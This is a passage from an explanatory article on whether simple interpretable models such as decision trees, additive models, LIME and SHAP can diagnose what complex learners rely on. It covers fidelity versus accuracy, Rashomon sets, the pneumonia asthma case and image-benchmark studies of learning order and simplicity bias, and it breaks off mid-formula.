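# Can simple interpretable models diagnose how complex learners behave on real datasets?

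## How a simple model can stand in for a complex one

Machine learning fits a model to past examples so that it can predict outcomes for new ones, such as whether a borrower will repay, what a house will sell for, or what an image shows. The models that predict best are often too complex for anyone to read. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of arithmetic with thousands or even billions of fitted numbers, and a set of boosted trees adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. Each step is simple, but there are too many for a person to follow. One way around this is to fit a second model, small enough to read, and draw conclusions about the large model from it. Whether those conclusions hold on real data depends a good deal on how the analyst builds the small model and what the analyst wants to learn from it.

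Researchers have used simple models to stand in for complex ones since at least the 1990s, when Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a trained neural network into a decision tree. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a small linear formula around one prediction at a time instead of describing the whole model. Rudin (2018) objected to explaining complex models this way in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that fields such as criminal justice and medicine should use readable models from the start.

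### Models a person can read

A *complex learner*, or black box, is a model whose route from input to output a person cannot follow. Rudin gives two possible reasons: the function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret, as with COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. A *simple model* is one that a person can read from end to end. A small decision tree for loans, invented here for illustration, might look like this:

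```
Missed a payment in the past year?
  yes: Debts above 30% of income?
         yes: predict default
         no:  predict repayment
  no:  Debts above 60% of income?
         yes: predict default
         no:  predict repayment
```

A linear formula for the same decision could be risk score = 5 + 20 × missed payments + 0.5 × debts as a percentage of income. The general form is f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ, with one fixed weight per feature. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, attributes much of its readability to the fact that the same change in an input always produces the same change in the output. One more missed payment adds 20 points for every applicant, whatever their debts. The fixed weights are also the formula's weakness. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, knows of no model in criminal justice or healthcare where a straight-line dependence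 on age is appropriate. The risk of reoffending, for example, ought to fall with age and then level off.

An *additive model* allows for this by replacing each weight with a curve. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, write it as

g(y) = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here h₀ is a constant, each hᵢ is a curve of any shape for one feature, and each hᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features. A surface lets a missed payment count for more when debts are heavy, as in the tree above. The function g sets the scale. It leaves a price unchanged and turns the probability y of a yes-or-no outcome into log-odds. A model without pair terms is a GAM (generalized additive model), and one that includes them is a GA2M. People read either model by looking at its plots, one for each term.

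Räz observes that every kind of model becomes less readable as the number of inputs grows. A linear formula with two thousand terms is hard to read, even though its form is simple.

### Three ways to get an explanation

To build a *mimic model*, or surrogate, an analyst runs the cases through the complex learner and trains a simple model to reproduce its outputs instead of the real outcomes. The mimic's target is therefore another model rather than the world. Páez bases an account of what such models can teach on this point in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*.

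TREPAN shows why access to the complex learner helps. An ordinary tree algorithm runs short of data near the bottom of the tree, because each split divides the remaining examples. To avoid this, TREPAN generates artificial cases at every node that satisfy all the conditions higher up, and has the network classify them. It chooses a split only after considering a minimum number of cases, which Craven and Shavlik set at 1,000. It next expands the node with the largest share of the cases on which the tree and network still disagree. However, TREPAN draws each feature's value from that feature's own distribution, so some artificial cases will combine values that no real person has, and the tree may use splits to describe how the network treats such cases.

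Auditors usually cannot query a secret model. Tan and colleagues instead use a fixed dataset of people's features and the scores they received. They fit an additive model to predict those scores, minimising the mean squared error.

LIME approximates a complex model near a single case with a simpler one. For a text classifier, it deletes random words from the document and records the classifier's output for each altered copy. It gives more weight to copies closer to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. It then fits a linear formula that uses at most K words. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. The explanation of one prediction relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing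 to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A formula that fits around one post may not fit around another, and if the classifier's output is strongly nonlinear within the neighbourhood, no linear formula will fit well there.

An *outcome model* is a simple model trained on the real outcomes, usually with the same data as the complex learner but without using the complex learner itself. The analyst reads the simple model and assumes that the complex learner found the same patterns. In the 1990s, for example, researchers on a pneumonia project distrusted a neural network because a rule learner trained on the same records had linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The assumption is plausible when a pattern is so strong that any competent learner would find it, but the outcome model alone cannot confirm it.

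Tan and colleagues use the outcome model more safely, by comparing it with a mimic. They fit both models, in the same additive form, to the same people and subtract one set of curves from the other. A gap between the curves suggests that the black box treats a feature differently than the outcomes warrant. A gap can also arise because the data are sparse in that region or because the black box uses features that the auditor lacks. Tan and colleagues say they cannot tell which explanation is right without further testing.

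*Post-hoc attribution* divides a single prediction of a trained model among the features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which does this with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Suppose a black box gives the average applicant a 20% risk of default. Its average output rises to 35% if we know only that an applicant missed a payment, to 30% if we know only that she has heavy debts, and to 60% if we know both. The missed payment therefore adds 15 points if we consider it first and 30 if we consider it after the debts. SHAP averages over the two orders, so the missed payment gets 22.5 points and the debts get 17.5, which add up to the 40-point difference between this applicant and the average.

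Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only this division meets three conditions. The shares must sum to the prediction, an absent feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not shrink when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that somebody must first decide what the model's output is when a feature is absent, because the proof leaves this open. Most models do not accept blanks, so the software has to fill them in, for example with values from other applicants, and the shares depend on how it does so.

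### Fidelity, accuracy and the Rashomon set

*Accuracy* is how closely a model's outputs match real outcomes, while *fidelity* is how closely a simple model's outputs match those of the complex learner. For yes-or-no predictions, the usual measure of fidelity is the agreement rate, the percentage of test cases on which both models give the same answer. For numerical outputs, it is often R², which is calculated by dividing the sum of squared differences between the two models' outputs by the sum of squared differences between the complex learner's outputs and their mean, then subtracting the result from 1. R² is 1 if the simple model matches the complex learner perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting that mean.

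*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists many variants of fidelity, including one computed separately for each class. This variant is useful when one class is rare. If a black box rejects 5% of applicants, a simple model that approves everyone agrees with it 95% of the time but misses every rejection.

Ten loan cases are enough to show how fidelity and accuracy come apart. Say the black box is right on eight of them.

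| Model | Right on | Agrees with the black box on |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 8 | 10 |
| Mimic that departs from it on one case it got right | 7 | 9 |
| Mimic that departs from it on one case it got wrong | 9 | 9 |
| Separately trained tree with the same two errors | 8 | 10 |
| Separately trained tree that shares one error | 8 | 8 |
| Separately trained tree with two different errors | 8 | 6 |

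A mimic with 90% fidelity can thus be more or less accurate than the black box. The separately trained tree is an outcome model. It is as accurate as the black box in every row, but the two can agree on anywhere from six to ten cases. With two possible answers, the agreement rate is 1 − a − b + 2c, where a and b are the two models' error rates and c is the share of cases both get wrong. Accuracy determines a and b but not c. Two models with 80% accuracy would agree on 68% of cases if their errors were independent. *Predictive multiplicity* is the usual term for such disagreement among equally good models, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) treats it as a problem for anyone who audits decisions about individuals.

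Craven and Shavlik ran the same kind of experiment on real data. On records of 303 heart patients, their neural network was right on 84.5% of test cases. The TREPAN tree agreed with the network on 94.1% and was right on 81.8%, while a tree from C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns directly from the outcomes, was right on 71.0%. Craven and Shavlik do not report how often the C4.5 tree agreed with the network, and the two accuracies imply only that it was at least 55.5%. On a set of DNA sequences, the TREPAN tree was right more often (87.6%) than it agreed with the network (85.7%). Agreement and accuracy can differ because, as *Faithful to What?* (2025) explains, fidelity measures alignment with a learned model, while accuracy measures alignment with the signal in the data.

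Equally accurate models can also rely on different features. The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models of a given kind whose error is within a small tolerance ε of the best. Leo Breiman named it after Kurosawa's film, in which four people give four accounts of one murder. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, illustrate it with loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO. They trained several kinds of model on 23 features of applicants' credit histories, then scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much each model's loss grew.

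| Model | Test accuracy | External risk estimate scrambled | Recent credit inquiries scrambled | Revolving debt burden scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Support vector machine (RBF kernel) | 72.7% | +15% | +1% | +12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | +1% | +8% | 0% |

The accuracies differ by less than their margins of error. Yet an analyst who read the logistic regression and assumed that the boosted trees had found the same patterns would be wrong about which feature the trees depend on. The models probably differ partly because credit features carry much of the same information, and a model can draw it from any of them. The analyst's mistake still matters, because anyone who wants to know what happens when one feature goes wrong needs to know which feature the model in use depends on.

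FICO's dataset is not unusual. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares near-optimal models from several model classes and finds, on every dataset it examines, that the choice of class can substantially change which features the models rely on most. This makes outcome models weaker evidence about a black box, especially when the black box belongs to a different class.

### From description to diagnosis

*Faithfulness* is stricter than fidelity. A faithful explanation identifies what the complex learner relies on, and matching its outputs does not guarantee that. Rudin gives the example of a black box that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the datasets Rudin has worked with, so a mimic could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, even though the black box never receives race as an input. Rudin would call such mimics "summaries of predictions"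 instead of explanations. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) takes a similar view without Rudin's hostility, describing explanations as statistics of a function, much as an average is a statistic of a sample.

Rudin also argues more generally that a mimic with perfect fidelity would make the black box unnecessary, so any mimic of a black box that is still needed must be wrong in some cases. A mimic that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases gives a wrong account of the other 10%. This is a serious objection when a defendant or borrower receives one of those wrong accounts. It has less force against a claim about the black box's general behaviour, which can still hold despite some disagreement if the analyst knows where the two models disagree.

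Rudin proposes replacing complex models with simple ones. When Rudin's team tried to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms they tested differed in performance by at most 1%. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues found a tree with seven leaves that was right about 72% of the time, matching the black boxes. A large Rashomon set would explain these results, because when very many models do about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple. In 2025 Rudin limited the claim to tabular data with noisy outcomes and acknowledged that complex networks dominate vision and language. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, are more cautious. They recommend readable models mainly where the underlying relationship is fairly simple, because requiring readability can reduce accuracy elsewhere.

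Because many different models can perform well on the same data, a simple model can replace a black box but is poor evidence of what the black box does. A hospital choosing a new risk score can follow Rudin's advice and use an interpretable model, but someone who has to judge a score already in use, or a language model, still needs a way to examine the existing model.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) propose in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that researchers treat interpretability methods as diagnostic tools, each with a stated use, and give up broad promises of "trust" or "understanding". Doctors use an X-ray to find a fracture and a heart-rate monitor to find an irregular rhythm, but they don't expect either to explain a patient's health. In bank lending, one of the paper's examples, the use is to advise rejected applicants on which low-cost changes would get their loans approved. A simple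 model that closely matches the black-box model overall could still fail at this if their few disagreements cluster among borderline applicants.

On this view, a diagnosis is a checkable statement about what the complex learner relies on or where it will fail. "The black box would have approved this applicant without the missed payment" is a diagnosis, because anyone with access can change the entry and run the black box again. "The tree splits first on missed payments" isn't one, because it describes only the tree. The newsgroup finding is also a diagnosis. If the classifier depends on header words, deleting them should change its output, and its accuracy should drop on text from other sources.

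A method needs testing before anyone relies on its diagnoses. Chen and colleagues suggest training some models on data with a planted false cue, such as a tennis player who appears in every picture of a racket, and others on data without it. The test is whether people who use the method can tell which models depend on the cue.

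## Pneumonia risk: a readable model exposes a dangerous rule

In the 1990s, researchers on a University of Pittsburgh project tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Home care costs far less than a hospital stay, but a high-risk patient who goes home may die. The researchers therefore needed a model that could estimate risk from what a doctor knows at admission. They trained a neural network but came to distrust it because of a rule about asthma.

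Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight models, including a neural network, a rule learner and a logistic regression (a linear formula for the log-odds of death). They trained the models on 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on another 4,352. About 11% of the patients died. Each record held 46 findings, such as age, blood pressure, X-ray results and whether the patient had asthma.

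*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner, which used two programs. The first generated rules, for example that a patient under 23 with blood oxygen above 47.5 is at low risk. The second chose a subset of the rules, and it could penalize a death among patients predicted to be at low risk much more heavily than a false alarm. When rules disagreed about a patient, the model used a weighted vote. The models had between 90 and 427 rules, so a doctor could read any single rule but would have struggled to follow a whole model.

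One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule does not appear in either of these papers. Rich Caruana, who co-wrote the 1997 paper, described it later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) and in a conference talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017).

### Why asthma looked protective

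The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the rule probably reflected a real pattern in the records. Patients with asthma tend to notice breathing trouble early and seek care sooner. Hospitals treated them as high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care. According to Caruana, this care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

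Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of asthma patients would die if sent home but only 5% die when treated in intensive care. The records show only the 5%, so a model trained on them will rate asthma patients as safer than the average patient, whose risk is 11%. That prediction is correct for patients who receive the usual care, and Caruana points out that an insurer could use it to forecast deaths, but it would mislead a doctor deciding whether to withhold that care.

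Cooper and colleagues had data only on hospital patients, so they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption, which fails for patients with asthma. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have tested it, but they ruled out such a trial as unethical.

The intensive-care explanation is plausible, but it rests on the doctors' judgement. None of the 46 findings records what treatment a patient received, so the models can't be used to check it.

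### From the rule to the neural network

The researchers inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma rule, but they never saw the rule inside it. The network had trained on the same patients as the rule learner, with asthma among its inputs, and it was more accurate. Since the rule learner had found the link between asthma and survival, the network presumably had too. If so, it would give asthma patients low risk scores, and doctors who relied on these scores might send them home.

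Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the networks had "certainly" learned the pattern. In his 2017 slides, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana wrote that the network "probably did, too". None of these accounts reports a test. The researchers could easily have run one by changing the asthma entry in an asthma patient's record to "no", lowering the record's count of diseases by one to match, and running the network again. A higher risk score would have shown that the network treated asthma as protective.

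The presumption is still reasonable. Logistic regression also gave asthma a negative weight, so two quite different methods produced the same result. And any model whose predictions match the death rate among asthma patients must give them low scores on average, whichever findings it uses.

However, the pneumonia models often disagreed about individual patients, despite their similar error rates. Cooper and colleagues compared five of them, including the network, when each predicted survival for about 40% of the test patients. At least one model predicted survival for 53 of the patients who died, but all five did so for only seven of them, and exactly one did for 21. The image experiments in the next section test more directly whether different models learn the same things.

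The team chose logistic regression over the network. Caruana and colleagues say that asthma alone would not have ruled the network out, because they knew several ways to fix that problem, such as retraining it without asthma patients. They were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive treatment, the network might have rated them as low-risk too. This reasoning holds even if the network had not learned the asthma rule, because the rule had shown that the data contained at least one misleading pattern, and nobody could read the network to look for others.

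It is less clear how much accuracy the team gave up. In the 1997 comparison, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. Caruana and colleagues cite a much wider gap on a second set of pneumonia patients, where the network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who had the bad outcome than to a random patient who did not, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

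*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) uses the second dataset, which covers 2,287 patients and counts severe complications as well as deaths. Logistic regression scored 0.83 after training on 800 patients but only 0.77 after training on 1,601. Cooper and colleagues suggest that their variable selection may have caused the drop. The rule learner scored 0.85, which was not significantly worse than the network. The wide gap may therefore be due more to one fitted formula than to the use of a readable model.

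### Fitting a GA2M to the same patients

Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the 1997 data with a GA2M, the additive model with pair terms. Every curve starts flat at zero. The algorithm divides each feature's range into bins, then cycles through the features many times. At each step, it fits a small decision tree to the model's remaining errors, using only one feature, and adds the tree's output to that feature's curve. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) describes this procedure for the explainable boosting machine, the current software version of the GA2M. The curves look like staircases because the algorithm builds them from trees and bins.

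The algorithm then freezes the curves and searches for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors. The 46 features in the pneumonia data form 1,035 possible pairs. Caruana and colleagues kept ten, a number they chose by checking performance on held-out parts of the training data, which brought the model to 56 terms. They repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples of the patients, averaged the results, and used the spread to draw error bars.

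The model scores a patient by adding up the terms in log-odds. It starts from about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 years old adds 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the patient's other terms cancel out, the total is −0.85, a risk of 30%.

Caruana and colleagues compared AUCs on this task and on a larger one, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

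| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable models did at least as well as random forests on both tasks, though the differences on pneumonia were small. Most of the GA2M's lead over logistic regression on pneumonia came from how the inputs were coded. Medical experts had divided age and other continuous features into ranges for the logistic regression, and when the GA2M used the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

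The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read in full. Caruana and colleagues instead sorted the terms for individual patients by how much each term added to the patient's risk.

The GA2M was trained to predict patient outcomes, not the old network's outputs, and the comparison includes no neural network. The GA2M's curves are therefore good evidence of what was in the records, but they don't show how the old network behaved.

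### What else was in the records

The GA2M also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, as well as for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana later added heart disease to the list. He suspects the same cause, since these patients also tend to reach care early and receive more of it. The rule learner had not produced rules about chest pain or heart disease, so someone who read its rules in the 1990s and deleted the one about asthma could have thought the problem was solved.

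The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and when the researchers looked at the data, they found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. The entry was zero for 91% of patients. The database used zero for both normal and missing values, so a model could not distinguish a normal heart rate from a missing one.

The age curve is harder to interpret. Risk was flat up to 50, jumped slightly at 67 and again at 86, and fell after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that changes in activity or insurance at retirement might explain the first jump, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They think the fall after 100 is probably noise, because the data include very few people that old. These are guesses, and they propose refitting the model on other samples to see whether the jump at 86 persists.

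### Repairing the model

A clinician can correct the asthma term, without changing the others, by setting it to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana and colleagues centre every term so that it averages zero across the training patients, so removing one does not raise or lower predictions overall. *GAM Changer* (2021) presents an interactive tool for this kind of editing.

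The clinician cannot determine from the records how far to raise the asthma term, because they do not show what happens to asthma patients without the extra care. The clinician also cannot use the usual accuracy test to judge the result. The test patients received the same care as the training patients, so a medically correct repair will probably lower the model's measured accuracy.

The editor also has to check the pair terms. Caruana notes that an effect can move from a feature's curve into a pair term that includes the feature without changing any prediction. If asthma appears in a pair, setting its own term to zero may remove only part of its effect. Fitting the curves first reduces this problem because the pair terms are then fitted only to what the curves could not explain.

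In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) suggest adding the missing information instead, such as whether the patient had recently seen a lung specialist. This requires that the information was recorded, but a model retrained with it would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk.

By 2017 Caruana was arguing that deleting the asthma column before training would not solve the problem, although he and his colleagues had listed it in 2015 among the possible repairs for the network. The asthma patients and their good outcomes would still be in the data, and a learner could identify these patients through related features such as wheezing or chronic lung disease. As Weld and Bansal explain, learning algorithms extract as much signal as they can from the features they have, including signal that belongs to a missing one.

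In the pneumonia data, a learner could recover a deleted asthma column exactly. The records list ten diseases, including asthma, and count how many of the ten each patient has, so subtracting the other nine from the count gives asthma. Suppose a linear formula gives asthma a weight of −0.3. If the asthma column is deleted, the formula can make the same predictions by lowering the weight on the count by 0.3 and raising the weight on each of the other nine diseases by 0.3. The effect would remain, but clinicians would no longer have an asthma term to notice and correct. Caruana therefore recommends keeping suspect features during training and editing the model afterwards.

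### Different curves from the same data

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared algorithms for fitting additive models on real and simulated data. They found that equally accurate models could differ or even contradict each other, so an analyst who reads one also has to ask whether another would look the same. Models that used only a few features could miss patterns and be unfair to rare groups of patients. Chang and colleagues judged tree-based models, which include the GA2M, the most trustworthy overall.

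In the pneumonia study, Caruana and colleagues also fitted an additive model with splines, smooth curves made by joining simpler pieces. Its age curve rose without the GA2M's jumps at 67 and 86, so a doctor who saw only that plot would have had no reason to ask about retirement. The spline model was less accurate than the GA2M. That is some evidence that the extra detail is real, but not that any particular jump is. The asthma finding is more reliable because asthma is a yes-or-no feature, with no curve to get wrong, and because the rule learner, logistic regression and GA2M all showed the effect in the same direction.

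The error bars on the GA2M's plots show how much a curve varies when the same algorithm is trained on different resamples of the patients, but not how the curve would differ under another algorithm. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) modifies the boosting procedure to give such uncertainty estimates a stronger statistical basis. Better estimates would help determine whether the jump at 86 is noise, but they would not help with asthma, because more records from the same hospitals would only make its apparent benefit look more certain.

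To check the doctors' explanation, researchers would need evidence of why some patients received more care. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (2026) looks for such evidence in intensive-care records, where the error is in the opposite direction and mechanical ventilation appears to increase deaths. This suggests that the data omit something about which patients doctors choose to ventilate. The study trains a language model, rather than an additive model, to predict ventilation from patients' measurements and clinical notes, then removes mentions of one medical concept at a time and recalculates the prediction. Concepts whose removal changes the prediction are candidates for the missing information, and the researchers add them to the data before re-estimating the effect of ventilation.

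The same method could test whether a mention of asthma makes admission to intensive care more likely. It would work only if doctors can say what drives their decisions, and some decisions may depend on cues they never put into words.

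## Image benchmarks: do simple and complex learners learn the same examples first?

Because a rule learner trained on the same records had learned the asthma pattern, the pneumonia researchers assumed that their neural network had too. Image benchmarks allow a broader test of such assumptions, because researchers can train many models on the same pictures and track which pictures each model gets right during training. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) did this with hundreds of neural networks in *Let's Agree to Agree*. Weak and strong networks learned the examples in real datasets in much the same order, but a boosted ensemble of simple classifiers learned them in a different order.

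### Measuring the order

Hacohen and colleagues trained N copies of a network from different random starting weights and tested them after each epoch, which is one pass through the training data. For every image x with label y, they calculated the share of copies that were right, which they call TP-agreement:

TPa(x, y) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[fᵢ(x) = y]

Suppose 20 copies of a network are each right on 60% of the images. Every image has a TP-agreement of 0 or 1 if the copies are all right on the same images, while most images have one near 0.6 if the copies' errors are independent. An image's accessibility score is its average TP-agreement over all epochs, so it is high for images that the networks learn early.

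On real data, the scores clustered at 0 and 1. After a few epochs of training on the ImageNet photo collection, 27 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, were all right about the same small set of images and all wrong about most of the others. Further training moved images from the second group to the first. Hacohen and colleagues found the same pattern on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), pictures of clothing and faces, and programming questions that a text network sorted by language. Copies trained on different random portions of a dataset still learned the examples in a common test set in almost the same order.

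Different architectures also learned the images in a similar order. Accessibility scores had a correlation of 0.99 between two groups of ResNet-50 copies and 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, a network of similar accuracy. The correlation between ResNet-50 and AlexNet was still 0.87, although AlexNet is much weaker, with an error rate of 45% on ImageNet against ResNet-50's 24%. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then others. On a set of small-mammal pictures, networks with all their nonlinear steps removed reached 43% accuracy, and the full versions reached 56%. The full versions first learned roughly the same images as the linear ones.

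Gradient descent alone does not produce a shared order. When Hacohen and colleagues trained networks on artificial striped patches, or on points from two overlapping clouds, each network learned the examples in a different order. The same happened when they shuffled the labels of the mammal pictures, so that the networks could only memorize the labels. The shared order seems to require both a neural network and the kind of structure found in real datasets.

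### Networks compared with other learners

To test whether a real dataset determines the order in which every learner learns its examples, Hacohen and colleagues used AdaBoost, which adds weak classifiers one at a time and trains each new one with more weight on earlier mistakes. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with up to 100 linear classifiers and compared the order in which it learned the images with the order for a small convolutional network. The correlation was 0.35. When they gave AdaBoost the internal features of a trained network instead of raw pixels, its accuracy rose sharply but the correlation fell to 0.05, so AdaBoost's low accuracy can't explain the mismatch.

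A small network is therefore a better first choice than a boosted model for predicting which examples will be easy for a large network. The evidence is less direct for boosted trees, which Hacohen and colleagues did not test. The correlations also come from different datasets, 0.87 for AlexNet on ImageNet and 0.35 for AdaBoost on CIFAR-10, though the gap between them is wide.

Other simple learners can give some guide to which images deep networks learn first. Mangalam and Prabhu (2019), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Shallow Learnable Examples First?*, fully trained random forests and support vector machines on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then followed deep networks through training. The networks first learned the test images that the shallow model got right, and this imbalance sometimes peaked within the first fifth of the first epoch. This is compatible with the AdaBoost result,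 because a shallow model can identify a broad set of easy images without learning them in the same order as the network. But on both CIFAR datasets, the network still misclassified some images at the end of training that the shallow model got right, even though the network was much more accurate overall.

Very easy and very hard images may account for much of the agreement between networks. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) measured agreement with error consistency, κ, which is 0 when two models' errors overlap only as much as expected by chance and 1 when they err on exactly the same images. Variants of one network had a κ of about 0.7, whether they differed in architecture or only in the order of the training data. At their average accuracy of 69%, this means that two networks are both right or both wrong on about 87% of images, compared with 57% if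 their errors were independent.

Meding and colleagues then tested 11 deliberately different models, including a vision transformer and a heavily compressed network. All of them, or all but one, were right on 46.0% of the ImageNet validation images and wrong on another 11.5%. With these images removed, κ fell close to zero for many pairs of models. For those pairs, knowing whether one model is right on an image from the remaining 42.5% barely helps predict whether the other is. An analyst would most want help predicting results on these remaining images, since people with no machine-learning background could already tell an easy image from an impossible one 81% of the time.

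### How much of a network a linear classifier explains

Hacohen's comparison counts right and wrong answers. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's success a linear classifier can account for. They measured success by mutual information, I(F; Y), the number of bits that the network's answer F gives about the label Y. With two equally common classes, a perfect classifier gives 1 bit and a coin toss gives 0. The part that a linear classifier L explains is

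μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

The last term measures how much the network's answer adds once the linear classifier's answer is known. If this term is zero, the linear classifier explains all of the network's success.

Nakkiran and colleagues calculated μ as a share of I(F; Y) at the point in training where the network first matched the linear classifier's performance. For comparison, they used a classifier that was right equally often but made its errors at random.

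| Task | Accuracy of linear classifier | Share explained by linear classifier | Share explained by random-error classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first five or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic wave pattern | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The third row is the most striking because a classifier that barely beats guessing explains three quarters of what the network has learned so far. Many linear classifiers do about equally well on that task, so Nakkiran and colleagues trained one to reproduce the network's answers. That makes it a mimic, unlike the linear classifiers in the other rows, which are outcome models.

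The network keeps this linear part as training continues, but it soon becomes a small fraction of what the network has learned. An 18-layer network reached more than 90% accuracy on the third task, which corresponds to about 0.53 bits of information about the label, while the linear classifier's 58% accuracy corresponds to about 0.02 bits. The linear classifier can therefore explain at most about 4% of the finished network's performance. Small convolutional networks explain more of the later stages, but they are much harder to interpret than a linear formula.

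Nakkiran and colleagues also warn that the network is not itself linear in the early phase. In one of their illustrations, a network closely matched a straight line on the data, but its boundary was very crooked elsewhere, so the line would poorly predict the network's behavior on inputs outside the training range.

### The same answers from different features

The FICO loan models were about equally accurate but relied on different features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built an image dataset in which the useful features are known in advance. Each image has a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. One class always pairs a 0 with a car, and the other always pairs a 1 with a truck, so either half of the image is enough to identify the class.

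Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on these pictures, then replaced either the digit half or the vehicle half with the same half of a randomly chosen picture. The networks did no better than chance with random digits, but their outputs hardly changed with random vehicles. They could have learned the vehicles, since one network reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle half alone.

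This is a problem for anyone who relies on fidelity. The networks trained on whole pictures were right every time, so the vehicle-only network would agree with them on about 95% of test images, even though it uses evidence that has no effect on their output. Swapping the halves reveals the difference.

The preference for easy features, usually called *simplicity bias*, can lower accuracy. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. In one synthetic dataset, a feature that needs one piece predicts the label 95% of the time, and many others that need six pieces predict it perfectly. The networks used only the simplest feature and reached about 95% accuracy, though they could learn the others and reach 100% when that feature was absent.

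If networks generally behave this way, simple learners are better guides than the AdaBoost result suggests, because a network will tend to depend on patterns that a simple learner can also find. A single yes-or-no entry such as asthma is about as simple as a feature can be. However, Shah and colleagues constructed their datasets to separate easy features from hard ones, and they only conjecture that the result holds widely. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that, in images where texture matters most, networks similarly learn from a few coarse patterns although the many fine ones are more predictive. By contrast, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) ranks the components that a network learns from the digit-and-vehicle pictures, and the top-ranked components suggest that networks do pick up the vehicle half.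 Both findings could be right, since a network might hold information about the vehicles that its answers do not depend on.

The amount of training data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. A model costs L bits to describe, plus D extra bits for each of N training examples because its predictions are imperfect, for a total of L + N × D. A complex feature has a higher L but a lower D, so it becomes the cheaper choice once

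N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

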